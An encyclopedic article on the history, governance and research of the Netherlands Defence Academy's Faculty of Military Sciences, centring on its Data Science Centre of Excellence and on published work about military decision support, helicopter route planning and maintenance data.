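# Military AI research at the Netherlands Defence Academy: history and structure

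## The Faculty of Military Sciences and the foundation behind its degrees

The Netherlands Defence Academy (NLDA) trains officers for the Dutch armed forces. Its two main sites are Breda, in the south, and Den Helder, the naval port in the north. Breda has the Royal Military Academy (KMA), which prepares officers for the army, the air force and the military police, and Den Helder has the Royal Naval College (KIM). The Faculty of Military Sciences (FMW in Dutch) is the university-level part of the academy and works in both towns. Its staff teach bachelor's and master's degrees and do research, which in recent years has included work on data science, artificial intelligence and autonomous systems. Some of that research belongs to the Data Science Centre of Excellence, which the Ministry of Defence set up with the faculty.

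The schools are much older than the academy. De Munnik (2008), in *Bacheloropleiding Krijgswetenschappen*, cites a history of the Breda school that begins in 1828. The 2005 merger joined the Breda and Den Helder schools to the Instituut Defensie Leergangen, which gave career courses to serving officers. Defence minister J.S.J. Hillen told parliament in a letter, published as the Staten-Generaal's *Oprichting Stichting Wetenschappelijk Onderwijs en Onderzoek NLDA* (2011), that their academic programmes and the research had gone into the new faculty. Hillen divided an officer's education into military training, personal formation and academic study. The academy's commander kept direct charge of the first two, but the academic part needed a different arrangement because the Ministry wanted it to end in a degree that civilians would recognise.

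### Fields, sites and degrees

The faculty works in three fields and offers a bachelor's degree in each: military systems and technology, war studies, and military management studies. In 2020 it set up a research centre for each field. Molendijk and Bertrand (2023) write in *Mensen, materieel en financiën bij Defensie* that the management studies centre works on organisational problems such as new technology and ethical leadership.

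The war studies bachelor's in Breda is a three-year degree, but officer cadets take it across four academic years because periods of military training interrupt it, according to Academion's *B Krijgswetenschappen* (2023). Academion is the agency the faculty hires to organise its accreditation visits.

The faculty runs two part-time master's programmes of its own. Military Strategic Studies, in Breda, has tracks in war studies, intelligence and security, and military management. Officers and civilians take it together. Military Technology, Processes and Systems, in Den Helder, covers systems engineering, data analysis and operations research (the use of mathematics to find good plans under constraints). Applicants need at least six years' work experience in the armed forces or at a company that works with them, and Academion (2023) names the aircraft firm Fokker and the shipbuilder Damen among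 the suppliers whose staff can enrol. Defence employees pay no fees for it, and everyone else pays the regular university rate, according to *Solve complex technical problems at Defence*, a page from the Dutch engineers' society KIVI. The faculty is also one of six partners in a joint master's in border management, with institutions in Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Spain, according to *European Joint Master's in Strategic Border Management* (2020) from NVAO, the Dutch-Flemish body that accredits degrees.

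The dean heads the faculty, which is part of the academy. The commander heads the academy, and the minister of defence answers to parliament for all officer training. The parliamentary papers on the faculty's legal position mention no command between the academy and the Ministry.

### Why the Ministry needed a foundation

In December 2002 the member of parliament Herben and colleagues moved that the government introduce the bachelor-master structure in officer training. Hillen gave the Ministry's reasons for wanting recognised diplomas in a letter of May 2011. Officers needed an academic education for the work they now did, and the armed forces were competing with universities for school leavers. Many officers would also leave at 30 or 35 under the Ministry's career model, and would find a second career more easily with a degree civilian employers accepted.

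By September 2010 NVAO had judged the bachelor's programmes positively and the education inspectorate had advised in the faculty's favour, but the faculty's legal status was an obstacle. The Dutch higher education act required a provider of accredited degrees without education-ministry funding to be a legal person other than the State, and the faculty was part of a ministry. Hillen therefore proposed a private-law foundation, the Stichting Wetenschappelijk Onderwijs en Onderzoek NLDA (SWOON), which would formally be the degree-awarding institution while the faculty continued to teach.

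Hillen had considered two other options. The first was to make the academy an autonomous public body, as the government had done with the Police Academy. He thought this far more drastic than the law required, since it would have put the military training at a distance as well. The second was to move the academic programmes to a civilian university. Members of the lower house raised this twice, and the minister's replies are in the Tweede Kamer's paper of the same title (2011) and in a Tweede Kamer supplement (2011) two weeks later. He argued that the training was strong because it combined military, personal and academic formation, with cadets living on site, and that subjects such as military strategy and the maintenance of weapon systems had no real counterpart in civilian faculties. He did, however, list the universities of Twente, Delft, Rotterdam and Amsterdam as existing partners.

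The decision was urgent because about 120 students were due to graduate, and without the foundation their diplomas would have had no civil standing. A graduation ceremony was already scheduled for 30 September 2011. The Ministry had the founding deed signed on 30 June, while members of parliament were still asking questions. A clause suspended the deed's effect until both houses had finished.

### The board, the money and the staff

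The foundation's board has five members and decides by simple majority. The academy's commander is an ordinary member and the only civil servant on the board. The first chair was D. Starink, a retired lieutenant-general, and the other members were Professor W. Lemstra, A.H. Lundqvist and J.F. Sistermans. The dean advises the board and may speak at its meetings but has no vote.

The Ministerie van Defensie's draft deed of foundation (2010) sets out the division of powers most clearly, though the signed text may differ in places.

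| Matter | Who decides under the draft statutes |
|---|---|
| New chair or deputy chair of the board | The board, after the minister's approval |
| Other new board members | The board |
| Members of the scientific advisory council | The minister, on nomination by the Commander of the Armed Forces |
| Teaching and examination rules | The board, with the advisory council's approval |
| Annual budget | The board, subject to the minister's approval |
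| Changes to the statutes | The board by a three-quarters majority, after the minister's approval |
| Dissolution | The board with the minister's approval, or the minister after hearing the board |

In May Hillen wrote that the board would arrange its own succession, but in June he told the lower house that every successor needed ministerial approval, which goes further than the draft.

The foundation has almost no money. The Ministry gives it about €20,000 a year for travel, attendance fees and the costs of meeting its statutory duties. It started with no property or reserves, and its board may not buy real estate or guarantee anyone else's debts. The Ministry provides the lecturers, buildings and laboratories free of charge. It employs the lecturers and pays their salaries from the defence budget. Under the draft statutes, the faculty board can appoint and dismiss people for teaching and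 research, but their contracts are with the Ministry, which is also responsible for the security checks beforehand.

In July 2011, Hillen was asked why the staff did not work for the foundation. He replied that the arrangement spared the foundation the administration, kept the spending under parliament's normal budget control, and let military personnel teach for a few years and then move to another defence post without any change in their legal position. He saw no disadvantages. His answer is convincing on administration, but he did not address whether a researcher can comfortably publish criticism of an employer who is also the subject of the research.

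### Questions about independence

Senators pressed harder on that point than the lower house did. The Eerste Kamer's report of the written consultation (2011) contains their questions and the minister's answers. Labour senators thought the plan was inconsistent because the government said it wanted to give the board a very wide margin of freedom, yet it put the academy's commander on the board and kept a say over who chaired it. GreenLeft senators asked how the advisory council fit with academic freedom, since its task under the statutes was to safeguard the foundation's independence, but the minister appointed its members on the nomination of the country's highest-ranking officer.

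Hillen answered that the statutes guaranteed the scientific independence of both bodies, and that this, together with the members' academic background and standing, made academic freedom "a given". He said that the minister's role in appointments merely expressed ministerial responsibility for the academy, and that the commander's seat was meant to keep the academic programme connected to the rest of the training. He also told the lower house that NVAO and the education inspectorate monitored quality externally, and that a university could offer no better guarantee.

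The safeguards for academic freedom rest largely on the people appointed and on restraint by the Ministry of Defence. Under the draft statutes, if the board cannot agree on a matter of academic freedom, the minutes must record the minority's arguments. Any member may first ask the advisory council for an opinion, but the opinion is not binding. The Ministry does not control NVAO, the accreditation body, but accreditation concerns the standard of degree programmes, not a ministry's hold over research topics. The minister can dissolve the foundation after a hearing, and so has the last word in any serious dispute.

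The Netherlands Court of Audit accepted the foundation, but observed that the budget law did not provide for financing a foundation in this way, and that the resulting hybrid would require constant attention to who was acting in which role. Hillen did not dispute this description, and told the Senate that the hybrid followed automatically from the choice to leave staff and buildings with the Ministry.

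Senators of the right-wing PVV had the opposite worry, that the foundation might let in people disloyal to the State. They asked about extremist contacts, dual nationality and the secrecy of military information in the curriculum. The minister pointed to the security screening of all Ministry employees and to confidentiality undertakings where the material required them. He saw no objection to dual nationals.

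### Research money from outside

In its first years the foundation received subsidy only from the Ministry of Defence. In March 2015 Hillen's successor, Hennis-Plasschaert (2015), told the lower house of a plan to let the faculty do research funded by national and international grants, which would pass through the foundation. The draft statutes had already listed subsidies and "other income" among the foundation's sources of funds, and the minister wrote that the existing statutes and administration were adequate for such projects. The central government's audit service would continue to check the accounts.

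The minister expected outside projects to increase knowledge on defence subjects and improve the faculty's position among research institutes. They would also give its teaching a base in research that other academics recognised, which the minister expected to help when the degrees' accreditation came up for renewal. The foundation, which the Ministry had created to award diplomas, thus also became the channel through which a faculty inside a ministry could join research consortia and receive their money. The minister named no grant or project in the letter, so it is evidence of a policy but not of how much income followed.

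Judging by its draft statutes, the foundation did not make the faculty a full university. Its stated purpose covers bachelor's and master's programmes, their degrees, and research in support of the teaching, but not doctorates. The accreditation decisions of 2023 and 2024 also concern only bachelor's and master's degrees. It is unclear from these documents whether the faculty has since obtained a right to award doctorates by another route.

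### Accreditation, staff and students today

The technology master's is the newest of the faculty's own degrees with a known first accreditation date. It was first accredited on 31 May 2017, according to EQAR's *Military Technology, Processes and Systems* (2017), an entry in the European register for quality assurance in higher education. NVAO renewed the accreditation in May 2023, and in June 2023 it took positive decisions on the bachelor's degrees in military systems and technology (EQAR, 2023) and war studies (EQAR, 2023). A year later it confirmed the accreditation of the Breda master's in *Bevestiging behoud accreditatie* (2024). The register lists the programmes as "niet bekostigd", meaning the education ministry does not fund them.

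Academion puts together the visiting panels in consultation with the faculty, and NVAO approves their membership. Academics from civilian universities chaired the panels for war studies and for both master's programmes. Jan Broeks, a retired lieutenant-general, sat on two of these three panels. The panels are independent of the faculty but familiar with the defence world. They rely heavily on the programme's self-evaluation and on interviews with people the programme selects.

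Their reports show how small the faculty's programmes are. In Den Helder, 20 lecturers filling 17.5 full-time posts were available for the technology master's at the end of 2022. Their department, where 84% of academic staff held a doctorate, also taught the technology bachelor's and some of the naval college's technical courses. The master's admits at most 30 students every two years, and the programme gave the panel all 14 theses it had available. In Breda, Academion's *M Master Military Strategic Studies* (2024) lists 19 lecturers for about 45 students a year. All 19 have doctorates, and 12 are professors at the academy or elsewhere. Just under 70% of those who enrol eventually finish. Operational duty takes priority, so officers can suspend their studies when they deploy.

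Faculty policy allots 30% of an academic's time to research, 60% to teaching and 10% to administration. For the 17.5 posts in Den Helder, that amounts to just over five full-time research posts, spread across every technical subject the department covers, from navigation and aircraft systems to command and control. AI research had to be done within that allowance or with people and money from elsewhere.

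The panels also saw too little data science in the non-technical degrees. War studies wanted to add data science to its bachelor's, but the panel that visited in December 2022 warned that the tightly structured curriculum left little room. The programme planned to work it into existing courses. In January 2024, another panel in Breda found that most master's theses used qualitative methods. It suggested that the faculty consider more quantitative methods and data science, especially in the management and intelligence tracks.

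## The Data Science Centre of Excellence and its professorship shared with Tilburg

The Data Science Centre of Excellence (DSCE) gave the faculty AI research posts in addition to the research hours included in its ordinary teaching jobs. The office of the Ministry's Chief Information Officer (CIO), which handles data and IT policy, helped set up the centre and has paid for doctoral research there. The centre's offices are in Tilburg, just east of Breda, and its head, Roy Lindelauf, is a professor at both the academy and Tilburg University.

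### From covert networks to a research centre

Lindelauf flew Apache attack helicopters for the Royal Netherlands Air Force before moving into research. According to a biography from The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a think tank, he earned master's degrees in aerospace engineering and applied mathematics at Delft and a doctorate at Tilburg in 2011. His thesis, *Design and Analysis of Covert Networks, Affiliations and Projects*, applied game theory and network theory to groups that operate in secret.

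Members of a terrorist cell need to exchange information without attracting attention. More links between them let orders travel faster, but one arrest can then expose more people. Lindelauf studied mathematically which network structures suit a group that has to balance speed and secrecy. A profile on the careers site AcademicJobs, *Rate My Professor Roy Lindelauf*, lists later papers analysing Jemaah Islamiyah and Al Qaeda (2013) and the network behind the attacks of 11 September 2001 (2018). These papers rank members with tools such as the Shapley value, a measure from game theory. A member's Shapley value is the average amount that person adds to the group, taken over every order in which the members could join. It can identify someone with few contacts who connects two otherwise separate parts of a network. The number of possible subgroups doubles with each extra member, so researchers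 have to approximate the value for large networks. The 2018 paper proposed a new way to do this.

Lindelauf developed bachelor's and master's courses at the academy in game theory, network analysis, statistics, data science and intelligence analysis. He then set up the centre with the CIO office and the faculty. Its exact founding date is unclear, but it existed in some form by 2022, when a magazine of the Dutch Ministry of Defence introduced him as coordinator of the "Defence Data Science Centre".

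The magazine article illustrates the kind of work he had in mind with a fictional country where NATO has a mission. Analysts have ten years of data on terrorist groups, covering 770 variables, and an algorithm turns the data into rules. One rule is that a group is very likely to attack a certain port if it has lost no more than four leaders and receives money from abroad. Another is that an attack within three months is unlikely if the group is internally divided. An expert responds with patrols guided by the predictions and a fake video meant to set the group's leaders against each other. Other software screens shipping and gives suspicion scores to a network of 70,000 people and businesses active in the port. It produces a list of a hundred potential suspects, and special forces make arrests and find explosives.

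The fake video goes beyond what the method can support. The rule is based on divided groups having attacked less often in the past. This doesn't show that dividing a group on purpose would prevent an attack, because something else, such as a loss of money or territory, may have caused both the division and the lull. Lindelauf said all the models already existed in academia, though intelligence services might need time before they could work with them. He also doubted that anyone should use them without conditions, and pointed to research on building privacy and transparency into algorithms.

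### What the Ministry wanted

The Ministry set out its long-term ambitions in *Defence Vision 2035*, published in October 2020. It wanted a technologically advanced force that used AI, big data and partly autonomous systems under "meaningful human control", with people keeping real influence over what the systems do. It also wanted an information advantage within NATO and the EU, and a reputation as a reliable partner that was more open with parliament and the public. Part of the reasoning was that technology would let the armed forces do some of their work with fewer people. The Ministry appointed a dedicated CIO in the same year.

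A strategy for data science and AI took longer. The CIO described how it was drafted in a memo of 17 May 2023, which the Ministerie van Defensie released with the strategy. The state secretary received a first version in October 2022. In January 2023 the Brouwer committee reported on the Land Information Manoeuvre Centre, an army unit, and stressed that experiments with information-driven operations had to comply with the law. A month later the Netherlands hosted the first international summit on responsible military AI (REAIM). The drafters then updated the passages on law and policy and moved the main themes forward. The CIO noted that a measure in the existing defence budget plans covered the costs.

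In the final text of its strategy, *Defensie Strategie Data Science en AI 2023-2027*, the Ministerie van Defensie chose five areas of application: unmanned autonomous systems, decision support and intelligence, logistics and predictive maintenance, business operations, and safety. It also set four goals for all of them: clear rules for managing data, better IT, more knowledge and skills, and a data-driven way of working. The Ministry acknowledged that responsibility for data was open to dispute, that units relied on their own local analysis platforms, and that it had too few senior specialists to guide the young ones it hoped to recruit.

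The strategy covers the academy under its goal of knowledge and skills. The Ministry promised to work more closely with the academy, tie its research more firmly to military practice, and include data science and AI in its officer training. The strategy does not name the centre, but the covering letter to parliament does, the Ministerie van Defensie's *Brief van de minister en staatssecretaris van Defensie* (2023). In it, defence minister Ollongren and state secretary Van der Maat wrote on 8 June that they were investing in a Data Science Centre of Excellence at the academy. They wrote that appointing a professor of data science there would secure the subject a place in military training and research. The letter does not give an amount. The Ministry also funds AI research at TNO, the national institute for applied research, and at the aerospace and maritime institutes NLR and MARIN.

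In July 2025 the state secretary sent parliament a wider Digital Transformation Strategy, with data, AI and autonomy as one of its five priorities. The accompanying *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Defensie* (Ministerie van Defensie, 2025) has a more urgent tone than the papers of 2023. It emphasises defending the Kingdom and NATO territory against a technologically advanced opponent, and its slogan translates as "combat power through computing power".

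### Two chairs and an office in Tilburg

Lindelauf holds the chair of Data Science in Military Operations at the faculty and an endowed chair of Data Science, Safety and Security at Tilburg University. An endowed chair is a professorship that an outside body pays for, usually for a fixed term. Such chairs are common at Tilburg, and the university's *Overview Endowed Chairs* includes professors sponsored by the chip-machine maker ASML, by Philips and by the Council for the Judiciary. It lists the sponsor of Lindelauf's chair as SWOON, the foundation through which the faculty awards its degrees.

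According to AcademicJobs, the subsidy comes from the Ministry and the five-year term began on 1 June 2023. The two accounts of the funding are compatible, since the Ministry subsidises the foundation. The start date and length of the term are less certain because Tilburg's list has no dates, but they fit well with the ministers' letter, which went to parliament a week later. If they are correct, the term ends in mid-2028.

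The start date of the academy chair is harder to establish. Tilburg University's staff profile, *Roy Lindelauf*, gives May 1996, but that is fifteen years before Lindelauf's doctorate and is probably when he joined the armed forces.

On 27 September 2023 Lindelauf announced that the centre would move into MindLabs, a new building in Tilburg's former railway yards. IO+'s *MindLabs Tilburg welcomes Defense Academy as a new partner* reported that the centre would occupy part of the third floor. Tilburg University, Fontys university of applied sciences, a vocational college and the city had founded MindLabs for research on AI and human behaviour, and by then it had 35 affiliated organisations. Lindelauf said that the centre would study cybersecurity, misinformation and algorithms for military decisions. He wanted to be close to the university's AI department and the Fontys journalism school.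 He also wanted to work "in the middle of society", because he thought that answering questions such as the ethics of AI required people from outside defence.

By 2025, Tilburg University had a research unit with the same name as Lindelauf's endowed chair. A vacancy from that year, *Full professor 'Cybersecurity'*, lists it as one of five units in the university's research centre for cognitive science and AI. The unit applies data science and AI to security and cyber problems, with special attention to ethics and transparent algorithms.

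### How a doctoral post works

A vacancy from early 2024 shows how the Ministry and the university divide responsibility for a researcher. Tilburg University and the faculty were looking for a doctoral candidate for the project "Resilient AI by Geometric Deep Learning". Geometric deep learning means designing neural networks around the structure of their data. For instance, a computer can list the members of a network of people in any order, so a well-designed model should give the same answer whatever the order.

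A year earlier, HCSS had advertised a post on explainable algorithms, whose results a user can trace and understand. The post was part of the ELSA Lab Defence, a consortium that studies the ethical, legal and societal aspects of military AI. The candidate would look for patterns in public data related to cognitive warfare, the attempt to influence what people think and decide.

| | Geometric deep learning (2024) | Explainable algorithms (2023) |
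|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The CIO office, through a doctoral grant | NWO, the Dutch research council |
| Who employs | Tilburg University | A university, apparently Tilburg |
| Who supervises or leads | Supervisors at Tilburg, together with faculty researchers | Lindelauf, Tim Sweijs (HCSS and the academy) and Marie Postma (Tilburg) |
| Place of work | The Data Science Centre | Not specified |
| Security screening | Required for work with the Ministry | Not mentioned |
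| Contract | 12 months, then 36 | One year, then three after a positive evaluation |

Neither advertisement names the university that would award the doctorate. It is very likely Tilburg, which appointed the 2024 candidate as its own doctoral student. The endowed chair is useful to the centre here because the faculty's professor of data science also belongs to a university that awards doctorates, whatever doctoral rights the faculty itself has.

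The posts differ mainly in how much control the Ministry had over them. The Ministry paid for the 2024 project and could exclude a candidate by refusing clearance, even though the contract was with a civilian university. A research council funded the ELSA post, and the advertisement did not mention screening, perhaps because the work used public data.

Herwin Meerveld, a serving officer with a master's degree in war studies, works at the centre and is a doctoral candidate at Tilburg University, where he studies data science for strategic decisions.

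### The 2024 review of military data science

Meerveld and Lindelauf (2024) wrote *Data Science in Military Decision-Making*, one of the centre's more substantial publications so far. They examined whether researchers focused on the opportunities or the risks of data science, and whether this depended on the level of war. At the strategic level, leaders turn political goals into military objectives. At the operational level they plan campaigns, and at the tactical level they fight on the battlefield.

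In February 2022 they searched nine databases and search engines for English-language, peer-reviewed articles published since 2010, using combinations of terms such as "military", "strategic decision", "algorithm" and "artificial intelligence". They left out books and conference papers. They screened titles and abstracts, keeping any article whose technique could in theory help military decision-makers, and then read the remaining articles in full. This left 158 articles from 46 journals. Of these articles, 77 were about military operations, and the others covered civilian subjects or matters such as the purchase of aircraft.

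They then sorted the articles by type of journal, research method and main focus. "Formal science" here means fields such as mathematics and computer science.

| Articles | Focus on opportunities | Focus on risks |
|---|---|---|
| All 158 | 68% | 32% |
| Formal science journals | 92% | 8% |
| Social science journals | 41% | 59% |
| Qualitative articles in formal science journals | 75% | 25% |
| Qualitative articles in social science journals | 35% | 65% |

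Differences in method explain part of the contrast, because formal science journals mostly publish models that solve a particular problem. But the contrast remains when only qualitative articles are compared. Meerveld and Lindelauf concluded that warnings about military data science rarely reach the people who build the models, and that policymakers who rely on social science get an overly gloomy picture of it.

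Among the 77 military articles, the operational level received the least attention. Articles about opportunities mostly dealt with tactical problems, such as choosing a drone for a mission, while those about risks mostly dealt with strategy, where many authors write about the danger of nuclear escalation. There was therefore a shortage of research on useful applications at the strategic level. None of the quantitative military studies focused on risks. Meerveld and Lindelauf thought that tactical problems were easier to express as data and needed smaller databases, and that civilian tools needed less adaptation for them. They suggested borrowing from civilian fields that also plan under deep uncertainty, such as forest management in a changing climate.

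They also argued that strategic decisions would be worse without such tools, and that leaders had a moral obligation to use data science where it could reduce the chance of failure. The article counts do not directly support these claims, because a shortage of articles is not evidence that the missing applications would work. The authors presumed, citing earlier literature, that data science improves decisions, and assumed without testing it that policymakers mainly read social science.

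Meerveld and Lindelauf excluded conference papers partly because they expected most of them to reappear as journal articles. In machine learning, however, the conference paper is often the final publication, so computer scientists' research on the risks of AI is probably underrepresented. The 8% in formal science journals is only about seven articles, so a few more would have changed the figure noticeably. Meerveld and Lindelauf also had to judge the focus and level of war of most articles themselves, because neither was stated. Both work at the centre, which has an interest in more research of this kind, though they reported no conflict of interest.

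The search took place in February 2022, nine months before the release of ChatGPT, so the counts describe the field before large language models came into wide use. Turning strategic problems into data is now much easier. Meerveld and Lindelauf mentioned a text-analysis method from 2020 that might help commanders if someone trained it on military language and reports. Current models can read such reports without special training, compare courses of action and carry out long analyses on their own. Their strategic advice is still hard to test, because wars are few and nobody can observe how a rejected plan would have turned out. The worry about human control has also become more practical, since staff officers may receive a long analysis that they have no time to check.

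### The centre in 2026

The centre planned its first conference for 2 March 2026 at MindLabs, with 150 seats. The year is inferred, because the DSCE programme gives the date without one. That date was a Monday in 2026 but fell on a weekend in 2024 and 2025, and before 2024 the centre had not yet moved to Tilburg.

The speakers came largely from the centre's military and academic network. They included Colonel Arnel David of the US Army's Task Force Maven, the retired US Air Force general Jack Shanahan, and V.S. Subrahmanian, a computer scientist at Northwestern University who had written a paper on cyber warfare with Lindelauf in 2020. The Ministry's Chief Data Officer and its deputy CIO, Brigadier General Bert Stam, also spoke.

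The programme lists eight people from the centre: Lindelauf, the coordinator Meerveld, the education coordinator Marierose Heineken-van Dooren, the assistant professor Andries van Beek and four doctoral students. Two of the students, Thomas Quadt and Major Mitchel Oosterwaal, work on AI in decision-making. Marianne Kramer studies explainable AI, computer vision and ethics, and no topic is given for Timo Westlake. The programme lists a second assistant professor of data science, Mark Patrick Roeling, under the academy.

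The workshops covered mostly the subjects Lindelauf had announced in 2023. In one, participants would make decisions under time pressure with and without data, to find out when models and dashboards help and when they hinder. Another was about the minimum requirements for responsible AI, including international humanitarian law, and the third was about disinformation concerning missions and exercises. These are plans for one day and give little indication of which of the centre's tools the armed forces use.

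Lindelauf still led the centre and held the Tilburg chair in 2026, according to the speaker list in b2match's *Defence Tech Day 2026*. In November, de Cuijper (2026) introduced him in *De Strateeg* as the academy's professor of data science and AI, for a radio discussion of how AI is changing war.

Lindelauf has also advised parliament on the policy that funds his centre. The programme for the defence committee's round table on 20 March 2024, *Informatiegestuurd optreden, Multi Domain Operations, en Defensie Strategie Data Science en AI* (Tweede Kamer, 2024), lists three academics in the session on the scientific perspective. Two of them, Lindelauf and Brigadier General Paul Ducheine, held posts at both the academy and a civilian university. The third, Galina Cornelisse of the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, had no listed tie to defence.

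The same overlap affects the literature. The centre's education coordinator and its head, Heineken-van Dooren and Lindelauf (2024), wrote the main published overview of Dutch defence AI, in *Leveraging Data Science for Defence in the Digital Age*, so they are describing their own employer. Lindelauf's HCSS biography likewise presents the centre as the Ministry's future main hub for data science and AI research. That is an ambition, and the centre is still small for such a role, with eight people on its conference programme.

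## Research on data and autonomy in the faculty's other sections

Researchers outside the Data Science Centre also work on algorithms, sensor data and drones. Much of that work appears in the faculty's 2022 yearbook, *Towards a Data-Driven Military* (Pijpers, Voskuijl and Beeres, 2023), which has fifteen chapters on how the armed forces use data. The dean, Patrick Oonincx, wrote in the foreword that the yearbook would from then on take a single theme and draw on all the faculty's departments. He chose data because it was central to Defence Vision 2035.

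Many of the faculty's researchers wrote about data that year partly because of the yearbook's theme, so a chapter is not proof that its authors had a lasting research programme. Leiden University Press, which publishes the yearbook's series, *NL Arms*, describes it as peer-reviewed. Oonincx is also the series' editor-in-chief, and the academy helped pay for the open-access edition.

### Who was working on data in 2022

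The first part of the yearbook is about the defence organisation, including its personnel and maintenance. The second covers decision-support tools, and the third covers the use of data in operations and the law that applies to it. A historical epilogue follows.

| Field | Authors | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation and weapon systems | Voskuijl, with Lindelauf and Monsuur; Theunissen | Planning helicopter missions; helping remotely piloted aircraft avoid other traffic |
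| Operations research | Van Ee, de Lima Filho and Monsuur | Routes for two patrol drones at sea that must support each other |
| Maintenance and logistics | Tinga, Homborg and Rijsdijk; Vriend, Tiddens and Jurrius; Schijvenaars and colleagues | Predicting failures; learning from several owners' data; whether the maintenance organisation can become data-driven |
| Intelligence | Horlings, Lindelauf and Rietjens | Information overload |
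| Cyber operations and law | Ducheine, Pijpers and Pouw; Zwanenburg and van de Put | Legal limits on information operations; biometrics on missions abroad |

Mark Voskuijl, one of the editors, is the faculty's professor of weapon and aviation systems. Paul Ducheine is its professor of cyber operations, and Sebastiaan Rietjens, who works on intelligence, also has a chair at Leiden. Lindelauf co-wrote three of the fifteen chapters, each with different colleagues. Others wrote the remaining twelve, so data research at the faculty was not confined to his centre.

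The chapters differ in how far they put ideas into practice. Tinga and colleagues used practical cases to test methods for predicting maintenance, including a prediction of how much metal would be lost to corrosion after five and fifteen months. Theunissen used a simulator in March 2022 to evaluate a system for guiding an aircraft towards an intercept. Horlings and colleagues described more generally how extra information helps an intelligence analyst at first, but makes decisions worse once there is more than the analyst can process. The helicopter chapter is the most useful to follow in detail because it gives the mathematics of a decision that military planners still make largely by hand.

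### Planning a helicopter mission

Lindelauf, Monsuur and Voskuijl started from how crews plan offensive air missions today. Experienced aviators pick the positions from which to attack, loadmasters work out weight and balance with simple tools, and planners choose routes by studying maps. This process is slow, prone to error and hard to repeat when the situation changes in flight. They thought it acceptable for simple missions, but not for several helicopters flying into defended airspace.

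Their example is a strike coordination and reconnaissance mission. Crews fly to a defined area, known as a kill box, and look for targets that nobody has identified in advance. They then direct other aircraft onto the targets and assess the damage. Planners must decide how many helicopters to send, what each one carries, how it gets there and how it searches the area.

The proposed system would need terrain maps, intelligence about radars and anti-aircraft missiles, and data on the available helicopters. For the route, it represents the airspace as a network of waypoints. Simulations estimate the probability that the enemy detects a helicopter on each leg between two waypoints. A program then looks for the route from entry point A to target B with the lowest overall probability of detection:

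minimise Σ −ln(1 − pᵢⱼ) × xᵢⱼ

Here pᵢⱼ is the probability of detection on the leg from waypoint i to waypoint j. The variable xᵢⱼ is 1 if the helicopter flies that leg and 0 otherwise. The constraints require that one leg leaves A, one arrives at B, and the helicopter leaves every other waypoint as often as it enters it, so that the legs join up.

The logarithm is there because probabilities multiply. A helicopter with a 90% chance of passing one leg unseen and an 80% chance on the next has a 72% chance of passing both unseen. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each leg has a fixed weight and the problem becomes the standard one of finding the shortest path through a network.

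As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose there are two intermediate waypoints, C and D, and the detection probabilities are 10% from A to C, 20% from C to B, 5% from A to D, 25% from D to B and 4% from D to C.

| Route | Total cost | Chance of arriving undetected |
|---|---|---|
| A–C–B | 0.105 + 0.223 = 0.328 | 0.90 × 0.80 = 72.0% |
| A–D–B | 0.051 + 0.288 = 0.339 | 0.95 × 0.75 = 71.3% |
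| A–D–C–B | 0.051 + 0.041 + 0.223 = 0.315 | 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.80 = 73.0% |

The three-leg route is the safest, although the enemy could spot the helicopter on the extra leg. A planner looking at a map could easily miss this route.

The paper pointed out that the same calculation can show which enemy installation is most worth destroying. In the illustration, suppose an earlier strike could cut the risk on one leg to 5%. A strike between C and B, on the original best route, would raise the chance of arriving undetected to 86.6%. A strike between D and B would raise it to 90.3%, because A–D–B would become the best route. The most valuable radar to destroy is therefore one that the original route avoided. An enemy can do similar calculations when deciding where to put its radars, which makes the problem a game between two sides.

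The paper states that a route must balance survival against flight time, but its formula includes only detection. It also switches between the probability of detection and the probability of being shot down, which can be very different. Multiplying the probabilities for each leg assumes that the legs are independent, but a radar operator who has glimpsed a helicopter on one leg will be watching for it on the next. All the results depend on estimates of enemy positions, which can be out of date within hours if missile launchers move.

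A second stage works out the exact flight path between waypoints, which would typically be 15 seconds to five minutes apart. It accounts for wind, fuel and the limits of the engine and airframe. If the waypoints are too close together, the first stage can propose turns that a helicopter cannot make. For searches inside the kill box, the paper suggested models from search theory. In an inspection game, for instance, a smuggler has more chances to move weapons than a patrol has to watch the site, and solving the game gives the best strategy for each side. Neural networks would help classify targets, and another algorithm would choose the order in which to visit them.

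The chapter also cites simulations of air combat in which the best attack formation of unmanned aircraft used some of them as decoys. It notes that commanders would be less likely to fly such a formation with people on board. Autonomy can therefore change tactics as well as replace pilots.

Lindelauf, Monsuur and Voskuijl surveyed existing methods and showed how these might fit together, but reported no test of the whole system. They conjectured that trials in a simulated environment could prove the methods' value. They presented the system as support for planners, whose hidden assumptions it could expose, but also wrote that all its elements could be automated. The proposal is plausible for planning routes, where good algorithms have existed for decades, but less convincing for the complete mission, because an error in an early stage, such as a missed radar, would carry through to every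 later stage.

### Maintenance data and privacy

Vriend, Tiddens and Jurrius studied how the navy could better predict engine failures by learning from other shipowners' data as well as its own, even though neither side may want to share its raw records. They used federated learning, in which each party trains a model on its own data and sends only the resulting model settings to a central server. The server combines the settings and sends back an improved model. According to the yearbook's figures, the data covered fuel consumption, engine speed and power from four generators on the *Stornes*, a civilian ship that lays rock on the seabed. Their model flagged unusual readings in blocks of six hours. They compared federated training with ordinary central training, including the data traffic each required, and identified where an attacker could interfere. A warship's engines run in less regular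 patterns, so the method would also need testing on warships.

Timmermans and Lindelauf examined a conflict between privacy and the performance of algorithms that use large defence datasets. Removing or blurring personal data protects people but can make an algorithm's results worse. According to the introduction by Pijpers and colleagues, Timmermans and Lindelauf considered this conflict from technical, moral and socio-political angles. They plotted possible technical solutions against privacy and performance, then considered a minimum threshold for each. A solution that falls below either threshold is unacceptable, however well it does on the other. The approach makes a choice easier to discuss, but where to set the thresholds remains a political and legal decision.

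### The technology master's and autonomous systems in Den Helder

Much of the faculty's technical research is based in Den Helder, in the department that teaches the master's in Military Technology, Processes and Systems. After the programme's first accreditation in 2017, NVAO made a second positive decision on 8 April 2020, in a follow-up check after three years. The published record of the third review, for which the panel visited in late 2022, gives a clearer picture of the research base. Academion reported that the programme had carefully followed the previous panel's advice, especially on student assessment, which had evidently been one of the main points for improvement in the 2019–2020 round.

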